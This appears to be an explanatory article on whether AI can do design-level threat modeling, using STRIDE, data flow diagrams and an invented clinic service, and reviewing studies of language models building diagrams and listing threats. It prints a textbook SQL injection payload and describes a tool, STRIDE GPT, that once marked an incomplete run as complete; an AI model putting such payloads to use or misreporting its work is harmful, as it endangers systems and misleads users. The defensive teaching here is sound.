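# Can AI Do Threat Modeling at the Design Level, or Only Find Bugs in Code?

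## Threat modeling and how it differs from finding bugs in code

Threat modeling means analysing a system's design to find how someone could attack it and to decide what to do about it. Engineers can start before any code exists, using a drawing of the system and a description of its purpose. In *Threat Modeling*, their 2006 account of the method Microsoft used, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues describe the practice as a methodical review meant "to discover and correct design-level security problems". Much other software security work involves looking for mistakes in code, which AI does extremely well by late 2026. Whether AI can also do threat modeling is a separate question, because a system can be open to attack even when every line of its code does what its author meant.

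### Four questions and a drawing

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modeling at Microsoft and now teaches it, organises the work around four questions, asked in order. A team starts with "What are we working on?" and describes the system. It then asks "What can go wrong?" to find possible attacks, and chooses a response to each by asking "What are we going to do about it?" Once that is settled, the team checks its own work with "Did we do a good job?" Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains why he prefers that people not rephrase the questions. Asking "What are we building?" can lead a team to reopen everything it has already built, while "working on" limits theLLM-free scope to what it is changing now. "What can go wrong?" avoids an argument about what counts as a threat. "What are we going to do about it?" allows for responses other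 than a fix, such as accepting a risk, passing it to someone else or dropping the feature. In one of his examples, a team stops collecting pictures of identity documents at sign-up after seeing how much work it would take to protect data it never uses again. The last question covers both whether the analysis was effective and whether it was worth the effort. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, sets a slightly lower standard by asking whether the team did a "good enough" job.

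An invented clinic booking service can serve as an example. Patients use a web application to book appointments and read their results. Support agents, who help patients by phone, use a separate support console. Both programs read and write the same records database. The web application also sends appointment reminders to an outside company, the SMS provider, which texts them to patients.

Teams often answer "What are we working on?" with a data flow diagram, which shows a system as four kinds of element. External entities are the people and systems outside the team's control, which here are the patients, the support agents and the SMS provider. Processes are running programs, which here are the web application and the support console. The records database is a data store. Data flows are the connections between these elements. The clinic has five: patients to web application, web application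 to database, web application to SMS provider, agents to console, and console to database.

The team also draws trust boundaries, which are lines where data or control passes between parties that trust each other to different degrees. One runs between the patients and the web application. The booking page may grey out a button that a patient has no right to press, but an attacker can bypass the page and send the request directly, so the web application has to check everything that arrives. For this reason, Hernan and colleagues redrew the salespeople's computers as plain external entities in their worked example, a system for collecting sales figures. They also noticed that their first drawing had a database that nobody read. The customer had not mentioned any readers, but they matter to the threat model, even if a designer might have called them out of scope, because anyone who can read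 the database can leak its contents.

To answer "What can go wrong?", many teams go through the drawing with STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. Shostack published the chart he used to teach it at Microsoft, where he had found that people brainstorm much better with some structure. It pairs each kind of threat with the property that an attacker violates. Applied to the clinic, the pairs look like this:

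| Threat | Property violated | Example in the clinic service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone signs in with a patient's stolen password |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a booking request on its way to the web application |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An agent cancels an appointment, denies it, and no log can settle the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A reminder text shows the name of a specialist on a locked phone |
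| Denial of service | Availability | A script books every free slot, so patients cannot get one |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A patient gets into the support console and gains an agent's powers |

Some teams also write abuse cases, which are short accounts of how someone could use a system's functions to cause harm. For example, an abuse case might describe someone who books the clinic's morning slots under false names and sells them.

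### A bug and a flaw in the same service

In 2014 the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, set up a Center for Secure Design because its members thought the field spent too much of its effort on bugs. The center's first report, *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014), distinguishes bugs, which are implementation problems, from flaws, which come from a mistake or oversight in the design even if they appear in the code. The clinic service has both a bug and a flaw.

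The implementation bug is in the box where patients search their own appointments by doctor. The programmer built the database command by gluing text together:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE patient_id = " + id
        + " AND doctor = '" + search + "'"
```

A patient who types a doctor's name into the search box gets the right list of appointments. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`. The first quotation mark closes the doctor's name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. The condition is now true for every row in the table, so the attacker gets every patient's appointments. This is SQL injection, a very old kind of bug, and developers fix it by sending the search text to the database separately from the command. The search box works as before, and the fix requires no decision from anyone at the clinic.

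A code scanner, a program that checks source code for known kinds of mistake, can find this. It traces data from where outsiders supply it to where it can do damage, and reports any path without a safeguard. Here the path runs from the search box into a database command. The scanner doesn't need any information about clinics or patients, and would report the same line in a restaurant's website.

The design flaw is in the way support agents reset passwords. A caller says they have forgotten theirs. The agent asks for a name and a date of birth and types both into the console, and if they match a record the console issues a temporary password, which the agent reads out. The clinic also prints the patient's name and date of birth at the top of every appointment letter. So anyone who has seen a letter (a flatmate, a former partner, whoever goes through the recycling) can phone up and take over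 the account. In STRIDE terms this is spoofing, with disclosure of the patient's records soon after. The code behind it amounts to this:

```
if record.date_of_birth == date_given:
    issue_temporary_password(record)
```

Nothing is wrong with either line. The console may also require agents to sign in, store the new password safely and log each reset. A tester would confirm that the wrong date fails and the right one works. A better programmer given the same specification would reproduce the weakness, because it is in what the clinic asked for. The procedure is unsafe because the letters carry the date and people other than the patient see them, and neither fact is in the code. The data flow diagram does not help much either. The phone call is between two external entities and involves no software until the agent starts typing, so the diagram has no arrow for it.

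The general weakness is well known. The US standards institute NIST used to recognise security questions as a way of proving identity. It withdrew them in part because they often rely on information that is "private but not secret", according to its *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, and a date of birth fits that description. NIST now also forbids services to prompt people for such questions when they choose a password. A language model trained on this sort of guidance might well flag the two lines above on general grounds, which a simple scanner would not do, but it still could not find out about the letters from the code.

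Repairing the flaw means changing what the clinic does. Arce and colleagues recommend stronger authentication for sensitive functions, such as password resets. The agent might therefore send a code to the phone number on record and ask the caller to read it back. That adds a connection from the console to the SMS provider, which creates new risks. NIST lists some of them, including an attacker persuading a phone company's staff to move the number to another device. Patients who have lost their phone need another way to verify themselves. Someone has to weigh all this against the risk of locking sick people out of their appointments. The clinic's flaw fits a rule of thumb from the software security author Gary McGraw, repeated by the security training organisation SANS, that bugs are numerous, small and easier to find by scanning, while design flaws cost more to change and take training to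 understand.

Developers tend to think of coding bugs first. In *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI*, a software engineer's account of helping at one of Shostack's courses, Yun (2026) writes that drawing the system comes naturally to developers but that "What can go wrong?" is less familiar. Yun describes the developer who has written down SQL injection and one other common coding bug and then feels stumped.

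### Cases that could be either

The line between a bug and a flaw is sometimes less clear. Suppose the clinic's web application shows test results at an address ending in a number, and a patient who changes the number sees somebody else's results. The program checked who the patient is but not whether this patient may see this page. If the design states that patients see only their own results, and the programmer forgot the check on one page out of forty, that is an implementation bug. If nobody decided who may see what, or the designers assumed that patients would only follow the links on their own home page, it is a design flaw, and adding a check to one page doesn't ensure that the other thirty-nine are protected. The code can look identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the designers intended. Arce and colleagues treat authorization as a matter for design.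 They want one shared component to perform an explicit check each time, so that programmers have less to remember.

The same report counts even injection, the flaw in the search box, among its design problems, on the grounds that a system should keep data and commands strictly apart. If the clinic's developers could reach the database only through functions that treat a doctor's name as data, they could not have written the bad line. OWASP (2025), the software security foundation whose top-ten list of web application risks many companies use, lists broken access control (first), injection (fifth) and insecure design (sixth) separately, though its editors concede that some overlap is unavoidable.

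A case from May 2026 is harder to classify. The Next Web reported that a language model had found a weakness in a product's login logic, which a criminal group planned to exploit on a large scale. The code enforced authentication in one place but contained hard-coded exceptions in another that contradicted it. Ordinary scanners look for crashes and dangerous data paths, so they would not flag this contradiction. The model inferred what the developers intended and identified that the exceptions defeated it, which comes closer to reasoning about design. But both parts of the contradiction were in the code, where a sufficiently careful reader could find them, whereas in the clinic's case one part is on paper sent by post.

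### What it would mean for AI to do this

The evidence from 2026 that AI can find bugs is strong. On November 4, OpenAI published the results of an automated system that looks for weaknesses in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, a single run validated 948 bugs that let an ordinary user take over a machine, and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per bug. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that the number of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed that year passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025, and that AI now finds flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them.

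This is possible partly because a program can often test such a find by running the attack and checking whether it gives control of the machine. The clinic's reset procedure cannot be tested this way, because it works as specified and the harm depends on who opens the mail.

Nobody has measured well how much of the whole security problem consists of design flaws like the clinic's. McGraw, drawing on experience, estimated in ADTmag's *Bugs Are Bad, But So Are Flaws* (2014) that "half of the problem is a design problem". Counts of known weaknesses probably skew toward code bugs, since OWASP admits that its own data is largely limited to what the industry can test for automatically. The share of design flaws may also be changing. Shostack expects the issues that threat modeling exposes to matter more as the industry eliminates memory-handling errors, a large family of bugs. The same reasoning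 would seem to apply if AI eliminates many other kinds of bugs.

Whether AI can perform threat modeling depends on what "perform" and "threat modeling" mean, and practitioners do not agree on the second. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 people at seven large organizations for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* and found no consensus on what threat modeling entails.

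In the most modest sense, AI does threat modeling if it drafts a list of threats for a person to work through. If any list will do, this hardly needs AI. STRIDE comes with a table of which threats apply to each kind of element: two for each external entity, all six for each process, and three for each data store and data flow. A short conventional program could apply the table to the clinic's drawing and print 36 entries. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, gives an example of the output: "User can be spoofed". That is true of the clinic and in a sense covers the password reset, but it doesn't mention dates of birth or letters. A draft is worth having when it includes such details and saves the person some work.

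In a more demanding sense, AI can do threat modeling only if it does it as well as an expert. Testing this requires scoring the AI's list of threats against a reference list made by people. The score can show what share of the experts' threats the AI found and what share of its own entries were real. But Hernan and colleagues warned in 2006 that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, and their own example shows that experts' lists can miss threats. After going through the sales system element by element, they used a prepared set of questions and found a simple attack they had missed, in which a salesperson could submit the same sales twice and win a trip to Hawaii. If their first list had been the reference, an AI that listed this attack would have lost marks for it.

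The most demanding meaning of "do threat modeling" is that people rely on the result without an expert checking it. A clinic without security staff would give the AI its documents, fix the problems it listed and open for bookings. The staff could judge whether each listed threat made sense, but the list wouldn't show them any threat the AI had missed. To catch the reset flaw, the AI would have to know about the letters or ask where else a patient's date of birth appears. The developers are unlikely to mention the letters, because another office sends them and the developers know of no connection between the letters and passwords.

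## Describing the system to be analysed

Before anyone can list threats to the clinic's booking service, they need a description of it. AI tools usually keep this description as structured text, because a program can check text and pass it to the next step. The privacy tool in *PriMod4AI* (2026), for example, stores each data flow as a record with its source, its destination, the type of data and how sensitive the data is. The clinic's reminder flow might look like this:

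```
flow:         appointment reminder
source:       web application
destination:  SMS provider
data:         phone number, appointment time, specialist's name
sensitivity:  health data
boundary:     leaves the clinic for an outside company
```

All later analysis depends on these records. If this one omits the specialist's name, whoever lists the threats has no reason to consider that a text message might be visible on a locked phone.

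### What each input reveals

A tool can build the description from several kinds of input, and each has different gaps.

| Input | What a reader learns about the clinic | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents | Patients should see only their own results | Whether all forty pages check this |
| Architecture diagram | The web application sends data to the SMS provider | What the messages contain, if nobody labelled the arrow |
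| Source code | The console issues a password when the date of birth matches | Where else the date of birth appears |
| Infrastructure as code | Which machines may connect to the records database | What the machines send each other, and why |

Infrastructure as code means files that define a cloud system's servers, networks and permissions. Software builds the system automatically from these files, so they are good evidence of what is running. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that a mistake in one goes live exactly as written. Design documents are less dependable and may not exist. *Code2UML* (Văduva, Andreescu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which over 60% of software projects lacked adequate architecture documentation.

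Disagreements between the documents and the code are worth keeping because they may point to implementation bugs, and a tool that merges both inputs into one description could lose them. All four inputs may also omit the fact that support staff read passwords out over the phone. That practice might appear only in a staff training script, or not be written down at all.

### How a language model builds the description

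The simplest method is to ask a language model for the diagram. Herwanto (2024), in *Automating Data Flow Diagram Generation from User Stories Using Large Language Models*, started from user stories, which are one-sentence statements of what someone wants from the software ("as a support agent, I want to reset a patient's password"). The prompt contained the task, instructions, the stories and an example of the output format, which was a table that a drawing program turns into an editable diagram. Herwanto and three software engineering instructors rated the diagrams for 17 projects, with five stories from each. GPT-4 Turbo's diagrams got a median rating of 4 out of 5 for both completeness and correctness, while GPT-3.5's got 2.5 for completeness and 2 for correctness.

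Those models are old now, but one of their faults is instructive. The arrows in their diagrams ran from people to processes to databases and hardly ever back. Herwanto attributed this to the example in the prompt, where data moved only one way. A diagram like that omits the flows that carry patients' records out of the database, and a threat modeler would look for leaks in those flows.

Long documents need an extra retrieval step. In *Facilitating Threat Modeling by Leveraging Large Language Models*, Elsharef, Zeng and Gu (2024) split twelve design documents into 500-character pieces and retrieved the relevant ones for each question, such as which components the design involves. Llama 2, a 2023 model, then wrote the answers. Human raters accepted over 75% of the answers, though that figure also covers questions about threats.

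If the input is a drawing, the model first has to transcribe it. The prompt in *A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery* (2026) asks for one node per box and one connection per arrow, with exact labels and "nothing added, nothing left out". If an arrow is unclear, the prompt tells the model to compare the arrow's number with the text that accompanies the diagram. In *Auspex* (2025), a user can start a threat model by uploading only a diagram. The model writes a description of the components, entry points and security boundaries, and later prompts use that description, including any mistakes in it.

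Code repositories are often too large for a model to read at once. Văduva and colleagues used a conventional program to condense each repository to the elements it ranked as most important, then had agents built on Anthropic's software draw the diagrams. About 86% of the relationships in the diagrams were correct, but on average the diagrams contained only 31% of the elements in the code. Much of the omission was deliberate, since a readable diagram has to leave things out. However, the omitted elements can still matter for threat modeling. For example, an old, unused administration page may rank very low and still let an attacker in. ThreatForest, a tool that draws attack trees, also starts from a repository, as do some commercial products.

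### Errors in components and connections

Several studies score components and connections separately. They use F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of reported elements that exist) with recall (the share of existing elements that the tool reported).

In *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures*, Albuquerque, Renan and colleagues (2026) gave o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, written requirements for two small systems and compared the services and links it proposed with those that programmers had built. In *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models transcribe 1,200 computer-generated diagrams. In *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications*, Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues (2024) ran nine conventional tools on 17 Java applications. The best was Code2DFD, which uses fixed rules to draw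 data flow diagrams from code. *Towards Automated Domain Model Extraction from Source Code* (2026) combined rules with open language models to recover a program's main concepts and the associations between them.

| Study and input | Extractor | F1, components | F1, connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque and colleagues, requirements | o3, no examples in the prompt | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Albuquerque and colleagues, requirements | o3, with examples | 0.97 | 0.82 |
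| Guo and colleagues, diagram images | Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Guo and colleagues, diagram images | GPT-5.6 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| *Towards Automated Domain Model Extraction from Source Code*, code | Rules plus open models | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Schneider and colleagues, code | Code2DFD, no AI | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the extractors, but connections score lower than components in every row. A component usually appears as a named box in a diagram or an entry in a deployment file, while a connection may exist only as a web address that a function builds while the program runs. One tool that Schneider and colleagues tested finds components by reading deployment files but cannot find connections until the system is running.

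Some extractors report connections that don't exist, and others miss real ones. Without examples, o3 linked too many services to each other. One conventional tool did the same on the Java applications, reporting 432 false connections along with 279 real ones. A reviewer can spend time removing false connections, but if a connection is missing, the analysis also misses its threats. The results for o3 come from one run on each of two systems. One of these, PetClinic, is a well-known demonstration program that was probably in o3's training data.

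Diagrams get harder to read as they become more crowded. GPT-5.6's score for connections fell from 0.94 on simple diagrams to 0.77 on difficult ones, and was 0.69 on a set of real network-style diagrams. A much smaller model that Guo and colleagues trained for the task beat GPT-5.6 on the computer-generated diagrams, with 0.92, but scored only 0.53 on the real network-style ones. Earlier in the year, *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (Ouyang, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, mostly small and cheap ones, on 2,431 questions about software diagrams. The best, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, answered 70% correctly.

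A model may also report a typical arrow instead of the one on the page. Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, tested this by reversing arrows, so that a diagram showed, for instance, animals as a kind of dog. Eight open models lost 33 percentage points of accuracy on average. GPT-5.4 lost nothing on diagrams with two boxes and about five points on those with three, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini lost ten and 33 points respectively. The stronger model has nearly overcome the problem, at least on diagrams this small. These errors matter for threat modeling because a surprising arrow, such as one showing an outside company reading the records database directly, is often the one that deserves attention.

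When AI agents map a system from its code, their accuracy depends on the kind of connection. In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) let agents explore generated programs of about 28 files with a budget of 20 actions, then compared their maps with the true structure. GPT-5.3-Codex found all the connections set up in a configuration file and 69% of the imports, where one file names another at the top. It found only 31% of the data flows and 15% of the calls between modules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found none of the 16 data flows. The test was harsh, since each model ran once, the budget allowed GPT-5.3-Codex to open only about half the files, and correct connections in the wrong format did not count. Still, a data flow diagram has to show data flows, and an agent that follows imports will miss many of them.

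Models do better on small pieces of code. In *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026), a language model correctly identified all the dependencies of 93% of the functions that the researchers checked by hand. According to the same paper, models find what a function calls much more easily than what calls it, but threat modelers often need to know what calls it. To judge the clinic's password reset, for example, they have to know every way somebody can trigger it.

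None of the studies in the table scored trust boundaries. The nearest evidence is the original test of Code2DFD in *Automatic Extraction of Security-Rich Dataflow Diagrams for Microservice Applications written in Java* (2023), where the tool found 89% of the basic elements but only about three quarters of the labels that mark security mechanisms. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), which analyses the code of AI agents, counts places where data crosses between levels of trust, but warns that nobody has validated the count. A boundary is partly a judgment about who ought to trust whom, so the code may not contain a single right answer to score against.

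### ACaM: conventional analysis first, then a language model

*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes what AI agents can do. In these agents, a language model chooses which tools to use by reading their descriptions, without seeing their code. Earlier studies it cites found that the description and the code did not match in 10% to 13% of cases. ACaM therefore derives each tool's abilities from its code rather than from its description.

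The paper's running example is an agent with two tools. One fetches the news and leaves its access key in memory that both tools share. The other sends everything in that memory to a server that stores the user's preferences. Each tool looks harmless on its own, but together they send the key to a server that doesn't need it.

ACaM starts with static analysis, which examines code without running it. The analysis divides the agent into components and the channels between them, such as files, network calls and shared memory, and labels each channel public, internal or secret. A language model can raise a label but never lower it. ACaM then fills in 19 fixed properties for each component, mostly yes-or-no, such as whether it reads a secret or runs generated code. It also fills in further properties that the language model proposes for that agent.

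Static analysis answers the questions that the code alone can settle and locks those answers. The language model answers the rest, which depend on what the code means. For instance, a program may branch on a user's role or on a user's language, but only the branch on role is likely to be a privilege check. Some answers are conditional. The preferences tool, for example, leaks a secret only if the news tool has put one into the shared memory. ACaM then passes settled answers from component to component until no answer changes. In this example, the condition is true, and a search of the finished model finds the key's whole path.

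To test this, Santra and colleagues labelled 24 agents by hand. Ten were real, and 14 were variants in which the researchers had planted leaks. They scored the properties by macro-F1, which averages F1 over the possible answers.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.814 |
| Static analysis alone | 0.934 |
| Both together (ACaM) | 0.983 |

The figure for the language model alone is generous because it uses the best of twelve set-ups for each agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a separate test on the planted leaks, language models could usually identify the secret and where it left the agent, but they got the steps in between wrong or incomplete 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM. In the other studies too, models recognised the parts more reliably than they traced how the parts connect.

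ACaM works only on Python code, and the same team planted the leaks and labelled the answers. It also relies on code whose purpose is fairly clear from the code itself, such as a preferences server that has no need of a news key. One feature worth copying is that ACaM records "unknown" when it cannot resolve a piece of code, instead of assuming that the code is safe.

### Checks that need no AI

In a simpler arrangement, the language model writes the whole description and a conventional program then checks it. The program can reject a flow that has no destination or no data type. It can also search the repository or the deployment files for each component and flag any it cannot find. *Reliable Graph-RAG for Codebases* (2026) proposes measuring the percentage of components in the model's map that correspond to a real source file.

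Inconsistent names complicate the lookup. A component might be called "patient portal" in the clinic's documents and `booking-web` in the code, and a checker that compares names would report it as missing. *Who's Who?* (2025), which uses language models to match components in documents with code, warns that an imprecise name at the start can cause errors in later matches.

A program can also check connections if it has something to compare them with. In *Structural Validation of LLM-Generated Microservice Decompositions Using Source-Code Dependencies* (2026), a language model proposes how to split a program into services. A parser then extracts the dependencies from the Java code, and a checker counts how many cross the proposed service boundaries. For a threat model, the same comparison could reveal connections in the code that are missing from the system description.

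These checks catch invented details more easily than omissions. A program can find a missing database by checking whether each entry in the deployment files appears in the description, but it has no similar list for finding a missing phone call.

### The phone call that the diagram leaves out

The clinic's data flow diagram has no arrow for the phone call that starts a password reset. Among the standard drawing rules that Herwanto lists is that every data flow must connect to at least one process, and a call between two external entities breaks that rule:

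```
patient                support agent --> support console --> records database
```

Nobody can find the reset flaw from this diagram, however well they reason, because it shows only a member of staff using a console. Better extraction would not help, since even a perfect copy of the diagram would have the same gap. If a language model read the support team's phone script and correctly added the call, a checker that enforced the usual rules would reject it as an error.

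The remedy is to draw the agent as a human process. This is reasonable because the agent, like a process, takes in data, follows a procedure and gives something back. The clinic can also change the procedure, much as it can change a program.

```
          name, date of birth
caller  ----------------------->  SUPPORT AGENT  <--->  support console  <--->  records database
        <-----------------------  (human process)
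          temporary password
```

The redrawn diagram replaces "patient" with "caller", because the agent has only a voice on the phone to go by. It also adds a trust boundary between the caller and the agent. The caller sends a name and a date of birth across the boundary, and the agent sends back a password. Anyone looking at those two arrows can see that the agent treats the date of birth as a password, and can ask who else knows it.

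STRIDE's table of threats per element grows from 36 entries to 43, with four more for the agent and three for the call. The old table already had an entry for someone impersonating a patient. But patients interacted with the system only through the web application, so a reader would have taken that entry to mean a stolen password at the login page.

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) has already extended the notation to cover people. It uses a data flow diagram to analyse how people supervise an AI system, and widens the idea of a trust boundary to include who has the right to intervene.

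Even the redrawn diagram leaves out the appointment letters. Including them would mean adding the office that sends them as another human process, which reads the records database and posts the date of birth to the patient's home. The diagram would then show the date of birth leaving the clinic on paper and coming back over the phone as proof of identity. Asking who else knows the date of birth gives a person or a language model a reason to look for that office.

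## Listing threats with STRIDE

Once a team has a data flow diagram, it can start on threat elicitation, the step of listing what could go wrong. Many teams use STRIDE-per-element, a procedure that Microsoft developed so that engineers with little security training could get from a drawing to a list. It fits in a few lines:

```
for each element in the diagram:
    for each category that the table allows for this type of element:
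        write "<category> threat against <element>"
```

The table below applies the STRIDE categories, listed by their initials, to the clinic. The last column shows the counts for the redrawn diagram, in which the support agent is a process and the phone call is a sixth flow.

| Type of element | Categories that apply | First drawing | Redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | S, R | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
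| Process | S, T, R, I, D, E | 2 × 6 = 12 | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| Data store | T, I, D | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Data flow | T, I, D | 5 × 3 = 15 | 6 × 3 = 18 |
| Total | | 36 | 43 |

Each link counts as one flow, even when data moves in both directions. Counting each direction separately on the four two-way links would raise the first total from 36 to 48.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* explains some of the gaps in the table. Elevation of privilege does not apply to a data store, because a store has no privileges of its own. An attacker can impersonate a person, and a person can deny having done something, but the other four categories make little sense for people. Logs, unlike other data stores, also get a repudiation line, because someone can flood a log with entries to hide an action and then deny it. If the clinic's database also keeps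 the record of password resets, its total goes up by one.

Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, traces the table to two colleagues' unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities and does not claim that it applies universally. It concentrates on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates. He suggests that another organisation might add "information disclosure by external entity" to cover some privacy issues. The clinic would need that line because its SMS provider is an external entity, for which the standard table lists only spoofing and repudiation. Neither threat covers what the provider itself might do with thousands of patients' phone numbers and the names of their specialists.

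More generally, going element by element can miss threats that arise between components. Hernan and colleagues concede that they cannot show that components individually immune to spoofing stay immune once connected, and add that threats frequently appear only when systems are joined. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) repeats the caveat from a test of STRIDE on power-grid equipment, where the method worked well for single components but could miss threats between them.

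### From generic lines to useful ones

According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012), once a team knows its elements, the list of potential threats is "automatically determined". Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for a tiny diagram, but says many or most of them are not meaningful. For example, if a component treats all callers alike, it doesn't matter whether one caller impersonates another. The same article says the real work, and the value, lie in analysing each threat. Shostack's diagrams at Microsoft typically had between 10 and 150 elements. At two or more threats per element, the largest would produce at least 300. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes an alternative method, lists this "threat explosion" and the lack of any built-in ranking among STRIDE's known weaknesses.

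Conventional tools can list threats without analyzing how they apply to a particular system. In *I'm Getting Information that I Can Act on Now*, Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024) gave 15 people, mostly software engineers and security experts, two automatically generated threat reports on a real vaccination-records system. The report from OWASP Threat Dragon, a free tool, contained 133 threats, of which 102 had descriptions such as "a generic tampering threat" and equally uninformative remedies. Six participants scrolled through so many of these that they missed the more detailed entries further down. They preferred the descriptions in the report from Microsoft's tool, which named technologies they could look up, but that tool marked every threat as high priority.

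A language model is worth using here only if it makes the lines specific and removes the irrelevant ones. For the clinic, that might look like this:

| Line from the fixed rule | What a useful list would contain | Fact it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, caller | Someone who has seen an appointment letter gives the patient's name and date of birth and receives a temporary password | The letters carry the date of birth |
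| Information disclosure, web application to SMS provider | The provider's staff can read which specialist each patient is seeing | The reminders name the specialist |
| Denial of service, web application | A script books every free slot | Booking costs nothing |
| Tampering, support agent to console | An entry if agents work from home, perhaps nothing if they sit at the clinic's own computers | Where the agents work |

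Removing a line is riskier than adding a detail, because readers won't see what the model has dropped. Hernan and colleagues give an example from their sales system, where data passes from a program to a database inside a single trust boundary. A theorist might skip that flow because both ends trust each other, but it needs much more attention if the database is on a remote machine. The drawing seems to put both on one machine, which may be a wrong assumption or a decision that nobody has made yet. A model should therefore list the lines it removes separately, with the reason for each, so that someone who knows where the database is can object.

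### Choices in the prompt

People who use a language model to list threats must decide whether to include examples in the prompt. Zero-shot prompting gives only the instructions, while few-shot prompting adds a few finished answers. Examples convey the format and level of detail far more quickly than a description would. They can also mislead the model. Herwanto's example with one-way arrows, for instance, produced diagrams full of one-way arrows. Similarly, if the prompt includes three threat lists from banks, the model's list for the clinic may focus on fraud and cover privacy less thoroughly.

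The prompt can also ask for step-by-step reasoning. For each flow, it might tell the model to write down, before naming a threat, what the receiver accepts as proof of identity and who else could supply it. For the phone call, the model would write down the date of birth and who else knows it. Many recent models reason this way without being told to, but a prompt can still direct them to the right questions.

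How much of the system a model considers at once probably affects what it can find more than any other choice. Twelve prompts, one for each element of the redrawn diagram, ensure that no element gets skipped. However, a prompt that contains only the phone call doesn't mention the office that posts the letters, so the model cannot connect the two. A single prompt with the whole system allows that connection, but the model may write at length about the login page and pass over the support console. A compromise is to go through pairs of connected elements. Microsoft's rule-based tool moved from elements to interactions in 2014, which Rains called a big improvement in *New Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool 2014 Now Available*. But the clinic's letters and phone calls would still fall into different pairs.

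*STRIDE GPT*, a tool that uses language models to write threat models, offers two of these arrangements. Its quick mode produces a threat model from a written description in one step. In its longer mode, a planner divides a codebase into subsystems, an agent examines each one, and a final pass checks for threats across subsystems. That pass could in principle find a threat that depends on two distant parts, but the result also depends on the planner. In an earlier version, the planner received an alphabetical sample of the files and left out two of the six services in a practice application from OWASP. The tool still marked the run as complete. Its developer has since changed the sampling, and the tool now records which subsystems it skipped or failed to finish.

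The fixed table helps catch this kind of omission. A short program can check that, for each of the 43 lines, the model has either written a threat or given a reason for dropping the line. This doesn't show that the threats are good, but it does reveal any service the model skipped.

### Two tests on 5G networks

Researchers at Carleton University have twice tested whether language models can apply STRIDE's categories, using the same six threats to 5G mobile networks. In both tests, the model receives a known threat and has to assign it to categories, which is the reverse of elicitation. A threat can belong to several of the six categories, so each test involves 36 yes-or-no decisions.

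The earlier test, *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2025), evaluated Sonar, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared four prompting techniques: neither examples nor internet search, examples only, search only, and both. Average accuracy rose from 63% with neither to 71% with both. The best model averaged 72% across the four techniques.

Those percentages look mediocre, and worse when compared with two trivial methods. The reference answers are 14 yeses and 22 noes, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 61% of the time. One that always answered "yes" would have low accuracy but a respectable F1.

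| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 61% | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 39% | 0.56 |
| Five commercial models, no examples or search (average) | 63% | 0.52 |
| Best small open model in the later test | 72% | 0.69 |

Without examples or search, the commercial models did about as well as a program with no knowledge of the subject. The reference answers, which come from earlier work by the same research group, partly explain this result. In one threat, an attacker impersonates the part of the network that registers phones. Every model called this spoofing under every technique and lost a mark each time, because the reference answer lists only information disclosure. But *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) defines spoofing as "impersonating something or someone else". AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy suggest that the models classified the threat from the network's point of view, while the reference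 answer was based on the user's. They acknowledge that their classification may not be the only valid one.

The models also tended to identify only the immediate threat. They classified eavesdropping as information disclosure, while the reference adds spoofing and tampering because an attacker who has recorded the traffic might replay it. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy consider this a serious limitation, since a model that ignores later consequences may understate a risk. Hernan and colleagues, writing for practitioners, advise against dwelling too much on follow-up consequences. After classifying the removal of a salesperson's system as tampering, though it could equally be denial of service, they also tell readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology". If a list contains the right attack under a debatable heading, the team can still address it. The classification test scores the choice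 of heading, so it is weak evidence about whether a model would have thought of the attack.

Part of the improvement from examples may also have come from the models copying an answer rather than learning something about STRIDE. One of the six threats involves forcing a phone to use weaker security, and one of the four examples in the prompt described a very similar attack with the same three categories. All five models got that threat completely right when they had the examples but no internet search.

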